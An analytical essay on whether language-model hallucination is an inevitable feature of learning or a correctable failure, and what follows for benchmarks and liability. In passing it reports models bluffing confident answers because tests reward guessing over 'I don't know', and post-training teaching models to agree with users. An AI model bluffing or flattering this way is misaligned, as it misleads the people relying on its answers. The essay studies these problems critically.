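# Is AI hallucination a structural feature or a failure? What the answer means for evaluation and responsibility

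## What a hallucination is and what the reframing claims

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent, confident tone as everything else, and researchers call this hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

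Most engineers treat an answer like that as a defect to reduce. Some researchers argue instead that such errors come with any intelligence that learns from finite experience, and that people should stop regarding them as failures. The dispute affects how tests should grade models and who is responsible when a false statement does harm.

The problem has shrunk since that test, but unevenly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three newer chatbots, asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, gave three confident but wrong expansions, one of them a stock-exchange fund. But Vladimir Gubailovsky, writing for the Russian outlet TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references, once a notorious problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps an index,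 scored from −100 to 100, that rewards correct answers, penalises hallucinations and does not penalise refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54. Zero would mean as many wrong answers as right ones, so the best models are well above that but still far from perfect.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as if it were sound.

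The word "plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. The phrase "presents as if it were sound" excludes fiction that a user asked for and honest hedging, such as "Perhaps some time in autumn", which is clearly a guess. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about grading, arguing that a test should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true".

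The definition includes the word "unsupported" to cover lucky guesses. A model that names dates at random will get Kalai's birthday right about once in 365 tries, but that answer has no better basis than the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so they would count the lucky date as correct. The broader definition seems better for someone who has to rely on the answer.

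Outdated knowledge is a different problem from hallucination. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard test) for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training data stop in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games in Paris, it answers Tokyo, which is wrong but matches its data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, makes the same distinction using a learner who still believes Chang'an is the capital of China. The distinction is useful because the Olympics answer calls for fresher data, while the birthday answer calls for a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, though, since a model that is given today's date and still presents a 2023 fact as current is closer to hallucinating.

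Lying also requires believing one thing and saying another in order to mislead. Three different birthdays in a row look like guesses, and nothing about them suggests that the model was withholding the correct date. Bluffing is a closer comparison. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to students in an exam who write down a specific answer they have little confidence in, because a blank earns nothing. Researchers disagree about how to treat such answers. Liu and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and they classify confident answers given despite uncertainty as a problem of faulty incentives. Kalai and colleagues put those answers at the centre of their account. Both kinds of error fit the definition above, and a user who receives a false date usually can't tell which kind it was.

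The term "hallucination" has stuck, although it fits poorly. A human hallucination is an experience of perceiving something that isn't there. Šekrst (2026) points out in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a model's false output does not, so far, correspond to any mental state or experience.

### Errors against the prompt and errors against the world

An intrinsic error contradicts the text the user supplied. An extrinsic error adds a false claim about something the text doesn't cover. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If a document puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the model's summary puts it in Rome, the error is intrinsic. If the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the error is extrinsic.

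The birthday answers were extrinsic hallucinations. To show an intrinsic one, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer, 1, could be worked out from the prompt alone.

An intrinsic error can even be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The model's date is correct but contradicts the source, which matters if the user wanted to know what the document said. Liu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while one who tests general knowledge might not.

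According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation extended it to any content the source did not support, whether or not it was true. Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, the term came to mean getting facts wrong. Bang and colleagues resist this last change and measure extrinsic errors against the model's training data, arguing that "the facts" can be hard to define and are sometimes disputed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures.

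Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a hallucination rate should first state what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then hallucinates if it makes at least one claim that is false by that standard. Arguments about whether hallucination is inevitable would benefit from the same definitions. A document in the prompt is finite and the model has access to all of it, whereas facts about the world are not bounded in that way and the model has access to only some of them. A proof that models will always make some errors about the world would therefore do little to show that a model must misreport a document in its prompt.

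### Pretraining, post-training, calibration and abstention

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns what plausible writing looks like. It can learn spelling very well this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't predict a pet's birthday, which follows no pattern.

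Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions copied from the training text, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that post-training also teaches models to agree with their users.

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

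A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate, because good calibration doesn't require knowing much. If a model gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday, its confidence in any one date is 1/365, and it would be right 1/365 of the time, so its calibration is perfect. But if it has to print a single date with no comment, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader won't see how uncertain it was. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, blames scoring that treats "I don't know" as no better than an error.

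Saying "I don't know" is the simplest form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Its price is coverage, the share of questions that a system does answer. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

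The first model answered 48% of the questions. The second, o4-mini, answered 99%, but its share of correct answers was only two percentage points higher, and it made nearly three times as many errors. Neither model is current, but any system with incomplete knowledge has to trade off answering more questions against making fewer errors.

OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is true but somewhat trivial, since a model that declines every question never errs and nobody would use it. The serious question is how much error remains when a model answers as many questions as people want it to. People who argue over whether error is avoidable often don't specify how many questions the model must answer.

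### The reframing and the three claims inside it

The reframing is the proposal to treat hallucination as a structural feature of intelligence under finite constraints instead of a failure. Bowen Xu, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues that finite experience can never guarantee correct answers about an unbounded future, so any system that generalises will sometimes generalise wrongly, as people do. Xu therefore suggests approaching hallucination as "a structural feature to be tolerated and made compatible with human intelligence". Xu grants that reducing errors in restricted domains is still worthwhile, and excludes outdated knowledge from the argument.

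The reframing often combines three claims. The descriptive claim is that some error cannot be removed. Mathematics and experiments can settle this, at least for a stated kind of model and a stated level of coverage. The evaluative claim is that tests should expect error and measure it differently, for instance by giving credit for abstention or by stating how confident a model should be before it answers. Whether they should depends on what the tests are for. The moral claim is that people should tolerate the errors, or place less blame on those who build and use the systems. No theorem about learning can establish the moral claim, because it depends on who could have prevented a given error, what prevention would have required, and who was hurt.

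Many writers accept one of these claims without the others. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a very strong descriptive claim, that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They therefore want new benchmarks and new architectures that can withhold an answer. In *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university guide for students, IIT Library accepts that hallucinations are inevitable and tells readers that fact-checking has become essential, which if anything adds to the user's duties. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, reject the idea that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models but still want to change the tests.

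The descriptive claim can be true while the moral claim is false, as an imagined case shows. A property company gives its caretakers a chatbot, and one of them asks for the load limit of an old goods lift. The figure appears only on a plate inside the lift and on one inspection certificate, neither of which was in the model's training data. No amount of text about other lifts would reveal the number, so the descriptive claim holds, and a model that has to name a figure will sometimes name the wrong one. The chatbot answers 1,000 kilograms, the true limit is 630, and the overloaded lift injures someone. The company could have added the certificate to the documents the chatbot reads, set the chatbot to decline questions about load limits, or told the caretakers to read the plate. Any of these would have taken very little effort. It would be absurd for the company to defend itself by citing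 a proof that finite experience makes some errors unavoidable, because the proof concerns what a model can infer from its data, and the company's failure was to let the model answer.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because an error can be easy to avoid and still reasonable to tolerate. The chatbots that invented meanings for "PGGB" could easily have avoided their errors by asking for more context, but those errors were close to harmless. Kalai and colleagues contrast made-up acronyms with false statements about elevator capacity to show that the harm an error does depends on its setting.

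Bowen Xu's word "tolerated" can mean accepting that learning systems make mistakes, as people accept that human memory does, or accepting a particular false statement that a company's product made to someone. The argument from finite experience supports the first reading. Bowen Xu does not discuss liability, so readers who take the paper as an excuse for developers are adding that step themselves.

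"Feature" also has two meanings. It can mean a property that all things of a kind share, such as friction in engines, which engineers work hard to reduce, or something people want, such as a sunroof in a car. Bowen Xu uses the first sense when he calls hallucination a "byproduct" of intelligence. People use the second when they suggest that a model's inventions might be valuable. Šekrst, for example, writes that extrinsic hallucinations blur the line between error and invention and asks when they begin to resemble human creativity. An argument about the limits of learning doesn't support that idea. Supporting it would take evidence that people gained something from the invented output that they could not have gained from a model that labelled its guesses as guesses.

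## The argument that finite experience makes error unavoidable

Bowen Xu set out the argument for the reframing in October 2025. If it is sound, it applies to anything that learns, including people. Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had already proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every computable model gets some computable function wrong. Bowen Xu accepts their mathematics but thinks they count too many kinds of error as hallucination, and starts instead from what learning involves.

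### From a learned mapping to unavoidable error

Bowen Xu describes a language model as a mapping, meaning a mathematical function that training has fitted to examples. However many words the model predicts along the way, the whole procedure turns an input into an output. Post-training changes the mapping, but the result is still a mapping. Few people would dispute this description, and it lets Xu apply to language models what researchers already know about simpler learners, such as a program that fits a curve to points on a graph.

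A model has to answer questions that its training data don't contain, just as a curve fitted to a set of points has to go somewhere between and beyond them. Nobody could put every possible sum into a training set, so a model that adds 14159 and 26535 correctly has probably generalised from other sums. But many different curves pass through the same points and differ elsewhere, so a learner can't tell from the points alone which curve is right.

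How much this matters depends on whether new cases resemble old ones. If they do, a condition Bowen Xu calls a closed world, more data will rule out more of the wrong curves and errors can become very rare. (Suzuki and colleagues made this point against Ziwei Xu's theorem, and Bowen Xu agrees with them on it.) In an open world, space, time and the range of tasks are unbounded, and nobody can list the tasks in advance. A machine exploring an unfamiliar planet, for example, may meet conditions that don't match those on Earth.

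Generalising is therefore always risky in such a world, but a system that never generalised would hardly count as intelligent. This is why Bowen Xu calls hallucination a by-product of intelligence.

### False memorisation and false generalisation

Bowen Xu divides hallucinations into two types. In a Type I hallucination, or false memorisation, the model contradicts its own training data. For example, it might give Marie Curie's birth year as 1876 when the data repeatedly give 1867. The human parallel is the "Mandela effect", in which many people wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Bowen Xu considers these errors correctable in principle, because the right answer is in the data, the data are finite, and developers can keep adjusting the model until it fits them.

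A Type II hallucination, or false generalisation, happens when several patterns fit the model's experience and it extends the wrong one. People did this when they concluded from limited observation that the Earth was the centre of the universe. Suppose a model has read the opening hours of hundreds of museums, most of which close on Mondays, and someone asks about a small museum missing from its data. The model answers that the museum closes on Mondays, but it closes on Tuesdays. Adding this museum to the training data would correct the answer, but some other museum would always be missing, so Bowen Xu calls Type II errors inevitable.

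The false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai fit this scheme badly. If the true date was in the training data, they were Type I. If it wasn't, they were Type II in the broad sense of a false answer about a case outside the data. But Bowen Xu also describes Type II as failing to give an answer that a person could have inferred, and nobody can infer a stranger's birthday. The museum answer at least extends a real pattern, whereas no pattern pointed to 3 July.

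### Hume, Russell's turkey and the missing guarantee

Bowen Xu traces the argument to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that no amount of past experience makes predictions about the future infallible. The standard illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey at the same time every day, and it concludes from this strong evidence that he always will, but one day he kills it.

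But Hume's point is only that we can't be certain a given prediction is true, and it doesn't follow that some prediction will be false. That stronger claim needs an assumption about how the risk of error changes over time. If a system has an independent one in a thousand chance of error on each new question, the chance that it has made at least one error after 5,000 questions is 1 − 0.999^5000, which is over 99%. But if the chance of error started at one in a thousand and halved with each question, the expected number of errors would be only 0.002, even over an endless series. No real model improves like that. New kinds of task keep arriving in an open world, so the risk probably doesn't fall towards zero, and Bowen Xu's conclusion that some errors will occur is very likely true. However, that conclusion is compatible with an error rate of one in ten or one in ten million.

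One of Bowen Xu's objections to Ziwei Xu's theorem, if it is sound, also applies to the open-world argument. Bowen Xu points out that real prompts have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could in theory include every one with its answer. Surely nobody could ever collect such a training set, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten pieces. But error is then unavoidable only in practice, for a system that has to answer whatever anyone asks, and it becomes less inevitable as the range of questions narrows.

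The turkey is also a slightly awkward example because Bowen Xu doesn't count outdated knowledge as hallucination. If the farmer changed his habits, the turkey's belief was outdated. The argument covers its mistake only if the farmer always planned to kill it, so that the evidence fitted both "he feeds me every day" and "he feeds me until I'm fat enough", and the turkey picked the wrong one.

### No free lunch

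Bowen Xu also relies on Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, no method of searching for the best solution to a problem beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction.

Ten closed boxes each hold a black or a white ball. A learner has opened seven and wants to predict the eighth. There are eight ways to fill the three remaining boxes, and in four of them the eighth box holds a black ball. If all eight ways are equally likely, any prediction has a 50% chance of being right, no matter what the first seven boxes contained or how clever the learner is.

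The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that all the ways of filling the boxes are equally likely. Under that assumption, the past has no bearing on the future, which isn't true of our world. If someone filled the boxes from a single bag and the first seven balls were black, black is the better guess for the eighth. Language models correctly answer sums they have never seen far more often than chance would allow, which they could not do if every continuation of their data were equally likely. So the theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but not that a learner with such assumptions must make many mistakes.

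Bowen Xu partly accepts this, granting that no agent could adapt to an environment with no stability at all. But once the world has structure, a learner's error rate depends on how much of that structure it has learned, and the theorem can't determine that rate.

### Wang's definition and the three treatments

The claim that error is inherent in intelligence, not just in current machines, draws on the work of the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system is always short of knowledge and resources. A system that had all the knowledge it needed, such as a complete table of solved chess endings, might be very useful but wouldn't be showing intelligence.

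Part of Bowen Xu's conclusion follows directly from Wang's definition of intelligence. If intelligence means coping with too little knowledge, intelligent systems lack the knowledge to be right every time. Someone who defines intelligence as, say, the ability to reach goals has no such reason to include this shortage in the definition. Wang's definition is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Type I errors are correctable, because a system with insufficient resources can't store its whole past perfectly. Its developers could correct any particular false memory but probably not all of them at once.

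Bowen Xu proposes three treatments for hallucination:

- People should tolerate it as a normal result of how deep learning works.
- Designers should build systems that stay adaptive, so that they keep revising their beliefs as new information comes in.
- Designers should make errors intelligible, by using representations closer to human concepts, so that people can see a mistake as a reasonable one.

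Bowen Xu doesn't discuss a drawback of the proposal about intelligible errors: an error that makes sense is easier to believe. Nobody would believe that a museum is open from "25:00 to 31:00", but a user could easily believe a false claim that it is "closed on Mondays". Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, suggests that more advanced systems may hallucinate less often but in ways that are harder to detect. An intelligible error helps the user only if the reasoning is also visible. If the answer is "Most museums close on Mondays, so this one probably does", the user can see what to check.

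Bowen Xu also concedes that in sufficiently constrained domains, more data and careful optimisation can often make hallucinations "rare or negligible". The property company's chatbot from the lift example only had to answer questions about one company's buildings. Many commercial systems have similarly narrow tasks, and the open-world argument gives little reason to expect frequent errors from them.

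### Being wrong and claiming to know

Even in an open world, the argument shows only that some of a system's best guesses will be false, not that the system has to present them as facts. The turkey could have thought "I'll probably be fed tomorrow" without predicting any less accurately. When a model outputs that a museum "probably" closes on Mondays, it has generalised, perhaps wrongly, but it hasn't hallucinated.

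Some hallucinations would survive this policy. A system that attached "probably" to everything would be tiresome and not very informative, so it has to state some things plainly, and a few of the things it has excellent reason to state plainly will be false. Finite experience makes those errors unavoidable. The error about Kalai's birthday is different because the model had no information about the date when it gave one. That is enough to explain why naming a date was a mistake, without appealing to any future surprise.

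Abstention is the obvious remedy, but Bowen Xu treats it inconsistently. Early in the paper, Bowen Xu objects to Ziwei Xu's theorem on the grounds that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". Later, Bowen Xu rejects the same answer as a cure for Type II errors, because nobody wants a machine that answers only from its records, like a database. For example, a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" shouldn't reply "I don't know" when asked for 1\*2.

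That is true, but the example doesn't involve the kind of risk the argument is about. Putting 1 in place of x gives 1\*2 = 1+1, which is 2. This is deduction, so if the two starting statements are true, the answer is certain, whatever is observed later. The example therefore shows a system going beyond its records with no chance of error.

The larger problem is that Bowen Xu considers only a system that abstains on everything outside its records. A selective system would answer 1\*2, hedge about the museum and decline to name the birthday. It could still misjudge which questions to answer, and there are mathematical limits on how well any system can make that judgement. Those limits are a reason to expect some mistakes in abstaining, but they don't make a system that never abstains any more reasonable.

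### Whether a detector only moves the problem

Developers could also train a second model to catch the first model's false statements. Bowen Xu replies that the second model has to generalise too, so it will misjudge some new cases.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They assume a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector is given the list but not told which world it is in. It receives true statements one at a time, can check whether the language model would produce a given statement, and must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible only when the detector could also identify which world it is in, which it can't do for most lists.

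Suppose that in one possible world every numbered statement is true, and that in each of the others, the statements are true only up to some number. A detector that has received statements 1 to 500 can't tell whether statement 501 is false or just hasn't come up yet. It has the same problem with the next statement however many it has received.

Detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds if someone labels false statements as well as true ones. But the proof assumes that the labels will eventually cover every statement, and the detector may give wrong verdicts for a long time before it settles. Still, the result shows that a detector's prospects depend on what information it has. A detector trained on errors that experts have marked has information that a model trained only to imitate text lacks. Karbasi and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models were poor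 at spotting other models' errors but improved greatly with even a little human feedback.

"Merely displaced" is therefore too strong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are false and a detector catches 80 of them, the user receives 20 false answers instead of 100. The detector will also block some true answers, which reduces coverage, but the user still benefits from receiving fewer false ones. Bowen Xu is right that no learned detector will catch every false answer.

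Some detectors, such as proof checkers, don't learn at all. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof checker is a program that does this by testing whether a fixed rule allows each step. Because the rules are the same for every proof, it can check an entirely new one without guessing.

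In November 2026 this kind of checking settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. No person could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on 21 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Any false starts Claude may have made don't matter, because the checkers would have rejected a false step whatever produced it.

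This refutes the idea that any filter on a fallible system's output must be fallible in the same way. It doesn't quite refute Bowen Xu's narrower claim, which was about detectors that learn.

Checkers are software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean's central checking program and its rivals. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers and by building ones with a mathematical proof of their own soundness. Breitner's checker, con-leche, is one of these, and it accepted the Riemann proof. A small risk of a programming or hardware fault remains, but unfamiliar questions don't increase it, and engineers can reduce it by running more checkers.

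### How far exact checking reaches

A checker can establish that a proof proves a certain formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short and experts had vetted it beforehand, but that isn't always the case. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, by the post's count, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

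Exact checking also works for software. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Here too, someone has to specify formally what the program should do, and language models increasingly write the specification. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collect examples of errors in translating claims into formal language. In one, researchers gave a model the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). When the model translated this into Lean, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5%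 of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Bowen Xu's point about detectors also applies here, because the translator generalises even though the checker doesn't. A perfect check is of little use if the translation is bad, and any claim that starts out in ordinary language needs some such translation before it can be checked.

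Most everyday questions can't be settled by proof, since no set of axioms implies Adam Kalai's birthday or a museum's closing day. A program can instead compare an answer with a record, such as by checking whether a cited article exists in a library catalogue or whether a load limit matches the figure on an inspection certificate. This comparison is exact if the claim and the record are in the same form, but it is only as reliable as the record. It is harder to check whether the article supports the sentence that cites it, because a person or a model has to interpret the article. So exact checking removes the need to trust the model in mathematics, in parts of software and for facts recorded in a reliable register. For everything else, people still depend on fallible judgement, either the model's or their own.

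### The comparison with human error

Bowen Xu argues for tolerating hallucination partly by comparing AI with people. In Adelson's checker-shadow illusion, two squares of the same grey look different because one appears to lie in shadow. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture seems to move. Xu argues that such errors come from the same mechanisms that make human perception work, and that hallucinations come from deep learning in a similar way. On this view, calling hallucinations categorically unacceptable applies too human-centred a standard.

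Barros makes a similar comparison, drawing on a neuroscientific account in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive and fills in gaps when the signal is poor, which is why someone walking through a forest at dusk may see a figure among the trees. Language models also fill gaps by prediction. But Barros's work is theoretical, with no experiments, and making predictions is a rather loose similarity. The blog post *Just noise in the neurons* calls the comparison misleading because models have nothing like senses or inner experience, but Bowen Xu's argument doesn't require either.

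Human error gives the descriptive claim some support. People are the best example of general intelligence studied so far, and they still make systematic mistakes, some of which seem to come with useful abilities. This can't show that every possible intelligence must make such mistakes, or how often a well-designed one would.

The comparison also suits some errors better than others. The checker-shadow illusion occurs because the visual system allows for shadows, which in ordinary scenes helps people judge the real colour of a surface. The wrong answer about the museum is similar, since the rule behind it usually works. An invented birthday is more like confabulation, in which a person fills a gap in memory with a plausible story, without intending to deceive anyone. Barros discusses confabulation among disorders. If it is the closest human parallel, the comparison gives little reason to think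 the behaviour is a normal part of intelligence.

The comparison with humans also doesn't settle which errors are acceptable. People use the answers, so a visitor who finds the museum shut has good reason to apply a human standard, despite Bowen Xu's worry about judging models that way. People also treat some human errors as worse than others. Most would forgive a witness who honestly remembers a blue car as green. They would judge a witness who recited a number plate without having seen it much more harshly, even if that witness pointed out that human memory is imperfect.

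## What the mathematical results prove about unavoidable error

Bowen Xu's argument is a reason to expect some error in an open world, but it can't determine how much. Other researchers have tried to settle the matter with theorems. Some come from computability theory, which studies what a program could do with unlimited time, memory and training data. Others come from statistics and concern what a model can learn from a particular body of text. People often quote the conclusions without the assumptions that determine which real systems a theorem covers.

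### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli imagine a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function they call the ground truth. A language model is any program that returns a text for every text it is given. Its developers can train it on as many correct question-and-answer pairs as they like. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

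The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. The list can be infinite, as long as a program could generate it.
2. List all the possible questions.
3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
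4. Go down the diagonal and define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. The ground truth is still computable, because a program can find it by running the models and choosing different answers. A small adjustment makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions. Answers can be any text, so the correct answer to question n can differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model 10, for example, is then wrong about question 10 and every question after it. The argument also works for a list of one model,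 so it applies to any computable model, although the ground truth then depends on the model.

For every model there is some possible ground truth that it gets wrong, but this doesn't show that every model gets the truth about our world wrong. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But the function in their proof is constructed only to contradict the models, and nobody needs to know its values. Their remark about abstention has the same weakness. They say that a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one it hasn't seen, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is close to Hume's point that an unobserved case could always turn out differently.

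"Hallucination is Inevitable: An Innate Limitation of Large Language Models" also lists some problems that people might actually pose. For example, writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, and for n = 50 there are more than 10^15 strings. No current model could finish that list. But the paper acknowledges that its theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach. Giving Adam Kalai's birthday takes no difficult computation, so the theorem doesn't explain why a model gets it wrong.

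Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that any model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. The correct answers don't depend on the models. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, someone could put the corrections in a table, check the table first and otherwise trust the model, and this would be the procedure that Turing ruled out.

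This proof is sound, but it covers only models that must answer yes or no every time. (Their diagonal proof of infinitely many errors has a mistake. It relies on k mod (k+1) taking every value repeatedly, but that expression always equals k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. Ziwei Xu's version doesn't have this problem.) Mohsin and colleagues add that users naturally ask undecidable questions, such as whether a loop in their code will terminate. But undecidability only rules out a method that works for all programs, and many individual cases are easy to decide, such as a loop that counts from 1 to 10.

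Ziwei Xu and colleagues make an exception for models that get information about the ground truth from outside their training examples, such as from a search engine or a database. The proof fixes the models' answers and then chooses a truth that contradicts them. If a system looks up its answers in an accurate register, changing the truth would change the register and therefore the answers. They also mention calculators, but these seem to be a weaker case, because a calculator is a fixed program. Combining a model with a fixed program produces another program, so the diagonal argument applies to the combination. The exception for search matters in practice because many chatbots now look things up.

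### How likely the errors are

A set of questions can be infinite even though people hardly ever ask any of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its reply to Ziwei Xu on this fact. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number at random, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of picking one of them is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

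"Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible" accepts the diagonal argument and strengthens it by constructing a single ground truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. The paper then proves that, whatever the ground truth is and whatever questions people tend to ask, some training method makes the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, given enough good data. It concludes that the diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice, so they must come from the data or the algorithm.

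The theorem assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and that every training answer is acceptable. Bowen Xu denies that the first assumption holds in an open world. The theorem also requires an enormous amount of data, because the training method in the proof is a "rote memoriser", which stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. It succeeds only if the training data include nearly all the short questions that people are at all likely to ask.

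For a 27-character alphabet (the letters and a space), with 4% of questions longer than 20 characters, the formula from Suzuki and colleagues requires about 2 × 10^33 training examples to keep the hallucination probability below 10% with at least 90% confidence. That is far more than all the text people have ever written. They also prove that in the worst case, a cleverer method wouldn't help much, because any method that assumes nothing about the truth needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They don't think real models need this much data, since language has patterns that a model can exploit. But their theorem doesn't use those patterns, so it can't show how much data would be enough.

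Their reply therefore succeeds against the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show that developers could have prevented a given error, because the error may have been caused by missing data that nobody could have collected.

Every answer the rote memoriser stores is acceptable, so it errs only when it returns a blank, which the proof counts as a hallucination. If a blank counted as "I don't know" instead, the memoriser would never hallucinate, even if it had seen only one example. More data would only let it answer more questions, so on that reading Suzuki's theorem is about coverage.

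### What abstention can't cover

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, studies coverage, meaning how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. The system receives yes-or-no questions and can reply yes, no or "abstain". Only a wrong yes or no counts as a hallucination, so a system that always abstains never hallucinates.

The result depends on pairs of sets that logicians call computably inseparable. The two sets have no members in common, and a program can list the members of each. But no program can sort everything into two groups so that all of the first set is in one group and all of the second is in the other.

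Suppose a computable system answered yes to every member of the first set and no to every member of the second, and could abstain on anything else. Counting each abstention as a no would then separate the two sets, which is impossible. So any computable system that never errs must abstain on some members of these sets, even though each of them has a definite answer.

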